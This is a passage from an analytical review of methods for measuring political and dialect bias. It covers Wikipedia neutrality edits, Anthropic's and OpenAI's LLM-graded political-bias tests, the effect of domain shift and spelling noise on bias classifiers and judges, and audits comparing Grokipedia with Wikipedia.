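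Some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable, because the neutral label means only that one editor left the sentence that way. In one pair, the original sentence said that a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many conditions, and the editor changed this to "treats", a stronger claim. A judge that flagged the new version would be applying the policy correctly but would still be marked wrong. Editors also revise each other's work, and over three years they made 142 rewrites of 39 facts in Wikipedia's entry on clean coal technology.

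Ashkinaze and colleagues checked one kind of label error. About 5.6% of the edits had nothing to do with bias, and relabelling that share of the biased sentences as neutral barely changed the average accuracy. This check doesn't cover edited versions that were labelled neutral but were still slanted. No second editor judged the same sentences, so the best achievable score is unknown. BABE's raters labelled the same sentences, which makes a rough estimate possible for that dataset. The 64% accuracy is good evidence that these models couldn't predict an individual editor's decision from a sentence, but weaker evidence that they couldn't recognise slanted wording.

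### Editors' rewrites and readers' preferences

GPT-4 did much better when the same researchers asked it to rewrite 200 of the biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it cut. It also changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about 4 for the editors. For example, one sentence described a language as "unfortunately" little used in Java. The editor changed only that word, while GPT-4 reworded much of the sentence.

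The researchers then showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's rewrite as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. The two preferences may be connected, because GPT-4 also corrected grammar and smoothed awkward phrases, and a polished sentence can seem more impartial than a clumsy one.

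The result shows that a model can match experts' decisions poorly as a judge and still produce text that the public considers neutral. Experts and the public may hold different standards of neutrality, as in the split between BABE's trained raters and the crowd, but no Wikipedia editors rated the rewrites. The comparison uses edits they made years earlier, perhaps in a few seconds, and some of them might have preferred GPT-4's version too.

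### Anthropic's paired political requests

Chatbots' political answers have no comparable record of editors' decisions, so developers have had to choose the standard themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) treats neutrality as equal treatment. Its test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics in US politics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or a funny story. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposing sides, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Like OpenAI's name study, the test measures bias by comparing two answers, and a one-sided essay is acceptable if the other side gets an equally good one.

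The test has three measures:

- Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both sides get similarly helpful answers.
- Opposing perspectives is the share of answers that include substantial counterarguments, caveats or expressions of uncertainty.
- Refusals is the share of requests that the model declines to help with.

According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description published with the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both answers and chooses whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the model gives the third option a probability above 0.5. For the other two measures, the model rates each answer separately on a scale, and an answer counts as hedging or refusal if the top two ratings on the scale have a high combined probability.

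Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard system prompt (text that a model receives before any conversation), which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. This may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini scored highest under the same conditions.

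Even-handedness scores leave out the direction of bias. A model that favoured the left in 5% of pairs and the right in another 5% would score 90%, and so would a model that favoured the left in 10%. Most people would consider the second model more politically biased. The name study accounted for direction by subtracting reversed stereotypes from stereotypes. Anyone who re-runs Anthropic's test could make a similar subtraction, because the grader's output includes which answer was better.

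Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Some requests are for research that supports a position. If the research mostly supports one side, an honest model will have less to offer the other, and the grader may rate the pair as uneven. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on factual accuracy appeared politically biased for this reason. Wikipedia's policy allows for this by giving views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Anthropic's criteria include accuracy in explanations but have no equivalent rule about proportion.

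### What 92% agreement means

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, so the company concludes that the models were much more consistent than people.

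The 92% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most pairs were even-handed. Anthropic reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and acknowledges that the imbalance limits what the agreement figures show. If each grader calls 10 pairs in 100 uneven, about the average for the six models, then 92% agreement and a kappa of about 0.55 mean that both flagged the same six pairs and each flagged four that the other did not. In that case, when one grader reported political bias, the other did too about 60% of the time.

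The human figure needs the same correction for chance, but Anthropic doesn't report a kappa for it or say how many of the pairs people called uneven. If they called a tenth uneven, 85% agreement would be a kappa of 0.17. If they called half uneven, it would be 0.70. Anthropic suggests that human agreement is a better standard for its graders than the raw figures or kappa. That would be reasonable if people had graded the same pairs, or at least a set with a similar share of uneven ones.

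The 92% is agreement between models and the 85% is agreement between people, so neither figure measures accuracy in the sense of matching human judgment. In the example above, if most people objected to exactly the six pairs that both models flagged, each model would match the human majority on 96% of pairs. If most people objected instead to ten pairs that neither model flagged, each model would match them on only 80%. The two models would agree with each other on 92% of pairs in both cases. Wessel and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude agreed well with each other when rating news articles, but much less well with readers.

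To measure accuracy, the company would have to report how often the grader's choices matched people's choices on the same pairs. It would also have to say who those people were, since liberals and conservatives may disagree about which of two essays on abortion is more persuasive.

Llama 4's low score for even-handedness depends partly on which model graded it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports in its appendix that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, given the same instructions, differed most on Llama 4's even-handedness, and that staff read the answers to find out why. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying only that the issue is complex. It also accepted some pairs in which one side got noticeably stronger arguments. Sonnet 4.5 marked both kinds as uneven. Its reading seems closer to the written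 criteria, which call for equally helpful answers.

The graders also differed on how much hedging counts as acknowledging the other side. To match GPT-5's ratings, Anthropic had to lower Sonnet 4.5's threshold for this measure from 0.5 to 0.1. The main results use 0.5, so they would probably have shown more answers acknowledging opposing views if GPT-5 had been the grader.

### OpenAI's five kinds of political bias

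OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades one answer at a time. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, and the five versions for each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the US border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't protecting the border.

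OpenAI looked for recurring kinds of bias in its models' answers and settled on five, which it calls axes:

- User invalidation means dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means repeating and amplifying the user's slant.
- Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage means stressing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
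- A political refusal is a refusal to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

GPT-5 in reasoning mode scores an answer on each axis and then gives it an overall score from 0 to 1. The Decoder reports an example in which a user asks why the United States pays for "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education. An answer that agreed with the criticism scored 0.67, and one that presented several views scored 0.00.

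By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than OpenAI's earlier models. Charged questions caused the most bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. This difference is a group disparity, which the test can detect only because it includes questions from both sides of each topic. The 30% reduction is compatible with GPT-5's fifth place in Anthropic's test, since OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models and used a different definition.

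To validate the grader, OpenAI wrote reference answers that illustrate the objectivity required by its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It used these answers both to develop the rubric and to check the grader's scores, so the check isn't independent of the rubric. The check shows that the grader can identify what OpenAI considers a good answer, but OpenAI reports no comparison with human raters. Its researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). People may be too suspicious, or the grader may miss bias that they notice. Deciding between these explanations would require human ratings of the same answers.

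The published version of the grader's instructions gives the name of each axis followed by an ellipsis. Outsiders can read short definitions of the five axes but can't see how the grader turns them into scores. For example, the score for asymmetric coverage depends on which views the grader treats as "legitimate", but outsiders can't see the criteria for that.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. At such a low rate, the estimate depends heavily on the grader's sensitivity, which OpenAI doesn't report.

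Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that the company never defines bias and instead measures several behaviours it wants to stop. OpenAI does call the five axes an operational definition, and any usable rubric has to describe behaviour a grader can see. But the objection is partly right, because none of the axes covers factual accuracy. An answer that calmly gave two sides of a question but got the facts wrong could apparently still score well.

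### Developers as their own examiners

Each company designed and ran its own test and used its own model as the grader. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that OpenAI ran its own evaluation. Developers also have a commercial reason to want good scores. According to Axios, an executive order by President Trump demands that companies doing business with the US government supply chatbots free from political bias.

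A grader might favour answers written by its own family of models. Anthropic tried other graders, including a competitor's, and reports broadly similar results. The even-handedness grades from GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.86, but that figure depends largely on Llama 4's low score, because there were only six models and four were within three points of each other. Better evidence against favouritism is that Claude, as the grader, placed Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of both Claude models. Anthropic also published its requests and grading prompts, so a sceptic can repeat the test with any grader. OpenAI says that publishing its definitions and methods will help hold it accountable, but it has not published the full instructions, so nobody else can repeat its test exactly.

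Using a different grader can't solve the problem that the developer chose the definition and then trained its models to meet it. Anthropic says even-handedness is its standard for both training and evaluation, and it has rewarded Claude for traits such as presenting several perspectives. A high score is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but not that the model would do well under another definition. Anthropic itself warns that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

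An outside study by the company Forum AI had much worse results, but it measured more than even-handedness. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). On elections, 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. An answer could fail for a poor source alone, and a chatbot can give both sides equally helpful answers that are badly sourced, so the 90% failure rate doesn't contradict even-handedness scores of about 95%.

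### The tests in 2026

Anthropic still uses the same 1,350 pairs and a Claude model as the grader. In April 2026, it reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the June system card (a safety report published with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic made a small change to how the test handles answers in unusual formats. Anthropic says this slightly altered the scores of earlier models, so small differences between cards may come from the test. In the same card, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 were about equally even-handed, but Sonnet 5 presented opposing perspectives nearly twice as often, which shows that the measures can change independently.

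Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives results with and without the system prompt. This addresses a weakness of the 2025 comparison, in which instructions to be even-handed may have raised Claude's scores. Without the prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23, mostly because Mythos 5.1 treated requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion more equally. The drop is too large to be chance, so the model probably improved by the grader's standard. But the graders Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had disagreed on 8% of pairs in 2025, more than the 3.4-point difference between the two Mythos models, and the card's section on political bias includes no new comparison with human graders.

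OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) don't include its political test. Each lists only one bias evaluation, the first-person fairness test from the name study. OpenAI may still use the political test internally, but these cards don't show whether the 30% improvement lasted.

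## Unfamiliar text: model cards, machine-written news and misspelt posts

Auditors often use a classifier or LLM judge on a different kind of text from the one it was built for, a difference researchers call domain shift. They may use a news classifier to label software documentation, or an LLM judge tested on edited prose to rate posts full of typing errors. Both still return a result for every text, so auditors can't tell from the output that the error rates have changed.

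### News classifiers on AI documentation

Model cards, like the one for the Dbias detector, have counterparts: data cards describe datasets, and dataspace cards describe the shared systems through which organisations exchange data. In *Investigating transformer models for textual bias detection*, Donald, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried to find bias in such documents with four encoders: DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA. All four reached about 77% to 81% accuracy on BABE's news sentences.

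The researchers found no labelled collection of model cards, so they made their own data. GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences for each of two business settings, contact-centre conversations and customer data uploaded by organisations, and half of each set was biased. For real examples, they searched Hugging Face's model cards for words such as "bias", "stereotypes" and "hateful". The search returned 786 links but only 69 distinct sentences, partly because many cards copy their warnings from a parent model. Human labellers marked 41 of the 69 as biased. The paper reports a kappa of 0.94 between two of the labellers, and 17 disagreements. But 17 disagreements on 69 sentences would give a kappa of about 0.5, so one of those figures must describe something else.

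The encoders scored 91% to 100% on the machine-written sentences, which Donald and colleagues attribute to stylistic patterns that such models pick up easily. The table shows the results on the real sentences, using the contact-centre version of the training data.

| Encoder | Accuracy on BABE | Real card sentences, none in training | After training on real card sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.5% | 37 of 69 | 12 of 14 |
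| XLNet | 79.7% | 43 of 69 | 12 of 14 |
| RoBERTa | 80.1% | 43 of 69 | 13 of 14 |
| ELECTRA | 81.1% | 45 of 69 | 12 of 14 |

A program that labelled every sentence "biased" would get 41 of the 69 right. DistilBERT got fewer right than that, and the best encoder got four more.

The last column shows results after training first on BABE, then on the machine-written sentences, and finally on 80% of the real ones, which left about 14 sentences for testing. The paper reports 85.7% accuracy for DistilBERT, a gain of 32 percentage points, but 12 correct out of 14 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 98%. Donald and colleagues warn that a few different test sentences could change the scores noticeably.

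It is also unclear which stage helped. In early runs, the BABE stage made RoBERTa worse, so the researchers left it out for that model, which then got the best score in the table. They report no run trained only on the 55 or so real sentences, and those might have been enough.

### Three changes with different remedies

When a classifier does badly on new text, the vocabulary, the base rate (the share of texts that are biased) or the meaning of the label may have changed. All three may have changed in the Galway study.

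The change of meaning is the most serious. An invented but typical example is the sentence "This model may reproduce stereotypes about women." BABE's raters were looking for slanted wording and would probably have called this sentence unbiased, since it is a plain and honest warning. Donald and colleagues asked GPT-4o for sentences that indicate whether a model or dataset is biased, and by that standard it counts as biased. A classifier that had learned BABE's definition perfectly would therefore get it wrong, and adjusting the threshold cannot fix this. The classifier needs new labels, which take much more work than rewriting an LLM judge's rubric.

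Unfamiliar vocabulary is a milder problem. New text may have the kind of slant the classifier learned to detect, but express it in words that were rare in its training data. Further training on text from the new domain can help, and some of that text can be unlabelled, because the encoder mainly has to learn how people use the words there.

If only the base rate changes, the classifier doesn't need retraining. The Rogan–Gladen correction can adjust the estimated overall rate of bias, but it can't identify which flags are wrong, and most flags will probably be wrong if bias is rare. The Galway test doesn't show how a classifier would perform when bias is rare, because the keyword search made biased sentences far more common in the test than they would be in complete model cards.

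An auditor can use a small labelled sample from the new domain to distinguish a change in the base rate from a mismatched definition of bias or trouble with the language. If sensitivity and specificity are about the same as before, only the base rate has changed. If they have fallen, someone can label the sample again under the original definition. If the classifier's output matches the second set of labels but not the first, it is applying the wrong definition. If it matches neither, the classifier probably has trouble with the language.

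### A news detector on machine-written news

The shift in *AutoJourn* (July 2026) looks smaller, from news written by journalists to news written by an LLM. The system extracts the arguments on each side of a Reddit discussion, and GPT-4o writes an article from a summary of them. Bias-detector, the BABE-trained RoBERTa from Ghosh and colleagues, then highlights suspect sentences. A classifier from the GUS-Net project labels the type of bias, and a third model suggests a neutral rewrite.

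The paper reports no human labels for the generated sentences. Its main evidence that the system reduces bias is that rewriting lowered the detector's own probability of bias by up to 91.5%. Dbias similarly used its own detector to score its rewrites. With this method, if the detector wrongly flags a harmless phrase as biased, deleting the phrase counts as a success.

A sample report on a 38-sentence article about trade between the United States and China suggests that this happens. One flagged sentence calls the trade conflict "a poignant example of the complexities inherent in international trade agreements". Another says that managing relations will require "a careful blend" of diplomacy and foresight, and the suggested rewrite deletes "careful". Both sentences use clichés of machine writing, and neither clearly favours one country. The type classifier still labelled them as nationality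 bias, with scores of 0.99 and 1.00, presumably because they name two countries. An auditor who counted flags by type would record two cases of nationality bias.

The precision, recall and accuracy reported in *Explaining News Bias Detection* imply that bias-detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the unbiased test sentences in BABE, and the older DA-RoBERTa about 3%. The paper gives higher false positive rates, 15.6% and 5.7%, but these seem to be shares of the sentences selected for close study (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). At 8%, a completely neutral article of 38 sentences would get about three false flags.

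That estimate assumes that the detector works the same way on GPT-4o's prose as on journalism, which nobody has checked. It may be optimistic even for journalism, because bias-detector may have been trained on BABE's test sentences. Looking at the influential words won't reveal which flags are false, because single words influenced bias-detector's false positives more strongly than its true positives.

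To validate the detector on this material, an auditor would need people to label generated sentences without seeing the detector's scores. The sample has to include unflagged sentences, because any biased sentences the detector missed will be among them. If 5% of sentences are biased, a random sample of 350 would contain about 330 unbiased ones, enough to measure a false alarm rate of 8% to within about 3 percentage points. Labelling the sample would cost about €950 at the rate paid to BABE's raters. But the sample would contain only 17 or 18 biased sentences, so a useful estimate of sensitivity would require a larger one. People should also judge the rewrites, since the detector can't distinguish a fairer rewrite from one that is merely blander.

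### Misspelt posts and LLM judges

LLM judges have no training set like BABE for new text to differ from, but researchers usually test them on clean text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee et al., 2026) introduced FABLE, a benchmark that measures how much spelling and punctuation change a judge's verdicts.

Each item describes a situation with two people and asks a question that invites a stereotype. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The researchers combined 42 questions with 91 pairs of names, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote a response to each of the 3,822 combinations. A judge then decides whether each response favours one person, favours the other or stays neutral. Favouring either person counts as biased, because the description gives no grounds for choosing.

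The researchers then damaged the responses in five ways:

- Typos swap, replace or delete letters.
- Informal spelling adds forms such as "u", "da" and "lol".
- The punctuation condition removes punctuation marks and capitals.
- The colloquial condition resembles informal spelling but ends sentences with particles from other varieties of English, such as "lah" or "yaar".
- The combined condition applies informal spelling, typos and loss of punctuation together.

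They did this at five levels of intensity and compared each judge's verdict on the damaged text with its verdict on the clean version. The table gives results at the level they consider closest to real posts. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how much combined noise changed the share of responses judged biased.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Typos: neutral to biased / biased to neutral | Combined: neutral to biased / biased to neutral | Change in share judged biased |
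|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3–12.3% | 240 / 2 | 288 / 0 | +7.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5–6.3% | 112 / 20 | 178 / 19 | +4.2 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7–1.8% | 31 / 9 | 36 / 22 | +0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7–2.1% | 30 / 24 | 28 / 38 | −0.3 points |

Llama's ratio of 120 to 1 under typos is the most extreme of these results apart from the combined condition, where no verdict changed from biased to neutral. The zero was partly luck, because three other random versions of the noise gave three or four such changes. The shift toward biased verdicts is well supported for the two weaker judges. Under combined noise, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse on 41 of the 42 questions for Llama and 39 for Qwen3.

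The noise changed few verdicts from Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Gemma has only 12 billion parameters and changed the fewest verdicts. GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts whatever the noise, and some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. The risk for an auditor using a current model is therefore much smaller than the headline ratio suggests, but small open models are popular for large audits because they are cheap.

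Noise can create a disparity between groups if the judge is sensitive to it. If two communities wrote posts with the same content, but one community's posts were as messy as those in FABLE's combined-noise condition, Llama would judge 44.7% of the clean posts biased and 52.2% of the messy ones. Noise could also distort comparisons between kinds of bias. Pooled across the four judges, 10.2% of neutral verdicts about religion changed to "biased" under combined noise, compared with 4.2% for gender and 3.7% for age.

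Ryu and colleagues chose the "realistic" level because about a quarter of the words in real text messages depart from standard spelling, but the combined condition altered 47% of words at that level. At the lowest level it altered 21%, which is closer to the rate in real messages, and changes from neutral to biased were still almost nine times as common as the reverse, summed over the judges.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, but can reach a biased one from a fragment that survives the noise. They didn't test this, and Llama may instead default to one answer when a text is hard to read. Of its 471 changed verdicts under combined noise, 393 switched to the second person listed, whom it already tended to favour on clean text. Qwen3's changes were less one-sided, with 131 of 242 switching to the second person, so a default answer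 probably doesn't explain all the changes. Reversing the order of the two people would help to distinguish these explanations.

FABLE also measures stability, and a stable judge can be consistently wrong. The researchers did not check whether the clean verdicts were correct, whether people would read the damaged responses in the same way, or whether the person chosen was the one a stereotype would point to. A judge might also be matching a misspelt name to the nearest option regardless of the stereotype. The results are still a useful warning, and Ryu and colleagues recommend a simple test before an audit of informal text, which is to add mild combined noise to a sample and see whether the judge's verdicts change.

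Running the text through a spelling corrector first is an imperfect remedy, because the corrector can treat dialect as mistakes. Ryu and colleagues left dialect grammar out of their noise for a similar reason.

### Dialect

African American English (AAE) has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions. Two studies in 2019 found that toxicity classifiers penalised it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. The first classifier labelled 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. For the second, the rates of wrongly labelling tweets as abusive were 26% and 4.5%. The second classifier was also more likely to miss white-aligned tweets than AAE tweets that people had marked as hateful, abusive or spam,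 which widened the apparent gap between the groups.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used simple classifiers that count words and short phrases, reasoning that any bias would then come from the training data. They trained a classifier on each of five collections, and all five put tweets with typically African American language in at least one abusive category more often than the comparison tweets. In one case, the classifier labelled 17% of the tweets with typically African American language as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. The tweets being compared had no human labels, so real differences in swearing could account for part of the gap. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same strong word, the gap shrank in most cases but didn't disappear.

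Much of the problem came from the people who had labelled the training tweets. When Sap and colleagues asked new raters about AAE tweets, the raters judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. Among raters told the tweet's likely dialect, the figure was 33.1%. Some of these raters may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Raters' attitudes also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

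In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to reduce bias by changing the model instead of the labels. They trained a second network to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, and trained the classifier to make that prediction fail. On one dataset, this cut the rate at which African American English (AAE) tweets were wrongly classified as abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%. On the other, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of that dataset's AAE tweets as toxic, so the classifier had almost no harmless AAE examples to learn from.

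Small classifiers with this fault are still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the popular toxic-bert scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024), an early study of LLM judges, tested three small models on 60 varieties of ten languages and language groups, including English, Arabic and Finnish. The models averaged 96% for consistency between dialects but only 49% for agreement with human ratings. The high consistency score is only partly reassuring, because it compares accuracy alone. A judge that underrated toxicity in the standard language and overrated it in a dialect could be equally inaccurate in both and score 100%.

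*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) examined the direction of the errors by giving 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same texts in standard English and in AAE. Eighteen labelled the AAE messages toxic more often. The average gap was 9 percentage points for toxicity, 15 for anger and 77 for "professional tone", although the question about tone partly tests the convention that professionals write standard English. The study used only 20 pairs of messages, all expressing frustration or confrontation, so the size of the toxicity gap may not hold for ordinary posts.

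The same study changed names in short biographies, which had far smaller effects, mostly under 5 points. The models rated people with Black names as 3 points more employable than those with white names, but rated writers of AAE as 31 points less employable. An auditor who tested a judge only by swapping names could conclude that it was fair, or even overcorrected, and miss the larger bias against AAE.

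Törnberg argues that the usual check, comparing a judge's labels with a small set of human ones, is unlikely to reveal such effects. An auditor would need about 350 harmless texts in each dialect to reliably detect a rise in false flags from 20% to 29%, and the human labels could share the judge's bias. Testing the judge on matched texts is more efficient. Because both versions have the same content, a systematic difference between the verdicts shows the effect of dialect without any human labels.

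The quality of the matched texts matters, however. Törnberg produced the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) notes that artificial AAE tends to understate the effect of the real dialect. In its test of six LLMs, sentiment labels differed between the AAE and standard versions for 15% to 53% of pairs. For a real audit, it would be safer to start from posts by people who use the dialect and have other speakers check that the standard versions mean the same thing.

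## One question, two instruments: Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, as a supposedly less biased rival to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia". Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026.

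Two audits compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles on politicians. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) used four LLM judges to rate whole articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, November 2026) used a small classifier on single sentences. Both found that Grokipedia's articles on right-wing politicians lean further in those politicians' direction than Wikipedia's do. The audits seem to disagree about left-wing politicians, possibly because they used different instruments.

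### Testing a sentence against a hypothesis

Koch and Posztos used Political DEBATE, an encoder with at most 435 million parameters. Unlike the classifiers in earlier sections, it has no fixed label for bias. It takes a text and a short claim about it, called a hypothesis, and outputs the probability that the text entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis is true given the text. For example, if Donald Trump tweets that New York is freezing and needs global warming, the hypothesis "Donald Trump supports global warming" should get a high probability.

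The developers trained the model on about 200,000 political documents, including tweets and congressional newsletters, each paired with a hypothesis marked true or false. A user can then write a new hypothesis, which works like a one-line rubric, without labelling any examples. This gives the small model one of the main advantages of an LLM judge, but it can't follow detailed instructions or explain its answers.

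Koch and Posztos split each biography into sentences, dropped those shorter than five words, and tested the rest against two hypotheses: that the author of the text supports conservatives, and that the author supports liberals. The two probabilities are separate, so a sentence can score high on both or on neither. They then defined two quantities:

lean = average probability for "conservatives" − average probability for "liberals"

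lean shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

A positive lean shift means that Grokipedia's biography of a politician scores as more conservative than Wikipedia's.

The opening example concerns Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who in April 2019 signed a law banning abortion once doctors can detect cardiac activity in an embryo. Wikipedia's sentence reports the signing and what the law prohibits. Grokipedia's also reports that cardiac activity is typically detectable at around six weeks of pregnancy, and it opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

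The opening phrase is presumably responsible, although Koch and Posztos don't report a score for the sentence without it. "Pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion use for themselves, and a sentence about signing a bill doesn't need it, though DeWine would surely accept the description and many readers would take it as a plain fact about him. People could reasonably call this mild slant or no slant at all, but the classifier went from near-certainty in one direction to near-certainty in the other.

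If most sentences score close to 0 or 1, as these two do, lean is roughly the share of sentences the classifier labels conservative minus the share it labels liberal. DeWine's whole biography has a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a lean shift of 0.126, or about 13 more conservative sentences in every 100.

### Republicans move right, Democrats move both ways

DeWine is a typical Republican by this measure, since the average shift for the 572 Republicans in the February 2026 sample was also 0.126. Grokipedia's biography was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of them. For the 590 Democrats, the figure was 53% and the average shift was 0.001. About half of the biographies would move right by chance alone, so the Democratic result looks like no change. Across all 98,013 people with biographies in both encyclopedias, most of them not US politicians, the average shift was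 only 0.002, so Grokipedia's general style can't explain the Republican result.

In Republican biographies, the average probability for "conservatives" rose by 0.129, while the average for "liberals" barely changed. In Democratic biographies, both rose by about 0.04, so lean, the difference between them, hardly changed. An auditor who looked only at lean would miss that Grokipedia's articles on Democrats contain more partisan-sounding text in both directions.

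Koch and Posztos then replaced party with a measure of each politician's ideology. DW-NOMINATE is a score calculated from votes in Congress, running from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). It doesn't depend on anything either encyclopedia has written. For the 1,022 politicians in the November sample who had a score, lean rose by 0.437 per unit of ideology on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia. The difference between the encyclopedias follows the line

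lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. The stretching is well supported as a description of the scores. Grokipedia's slope was about twice Wikipedia's among current members of Congress, within each party, and in the third of article pairs closest in length. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten some articles in March, and the average shifts were nearly the same in November as in February.

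But the stretching isn't symmetrical. A Republican with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, while a Democrat with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.30, so moderate Democrats move right as well. The constant of 0.067 adds a rightward shift at every point on the scale, so "no party favouritism" is a generous reading of the equation.

Koch and Posztos also looked for favouritism towards candidates Musk backed. His campaign group, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172 on average, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few politicians, the test can only rule out an extra shift larger than about 0.07.

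### Describing a position or taking a side

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions. They cite Wikipedia's slope of 0.210 as evidence. Wikipedia's editors have more conservative positions to describe when they write about more conservative senators, but presumably don't become more conservative themselves.

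This could account for the main result without any difference in framing. Suppose that 10% of the sentences in Wikipedia's article on a conservative senator describe conservative positions, compared with 20% in Grokipedia's article, all in neutral words. If the classifier scores those sentences near 1 and the rest near 0, the lean doubles from about 0.10 to 0.20, although neither author has taken a side. Koch and Posztos found a doubling. Their check on articles of similar length makes length an unlikely explanation, but two articles of equal length can devote different shares of their text to policy.

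Koch and Posztos also confirmed the pattern without a language model, by counting two-word phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress. They found that Grokipedia uses these phrases more than Wikipedia does in biographies of Republicans but not of Democrats. This check has the same weakness, because an article that described more of a senator's speeches and bills would probably contain more of those phrases, however neutral its tone.

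The classifier may have difficulty because of the texts it was trained on. People who write tweets or congressional newsletters usually express their own views, so a model trained on such texts can treat a partisan position as the writer's own. In an encyclopedia, the views in a sentence mostly belong to the person the article is about. This is a serious form of domain shift because the same words need a different label.

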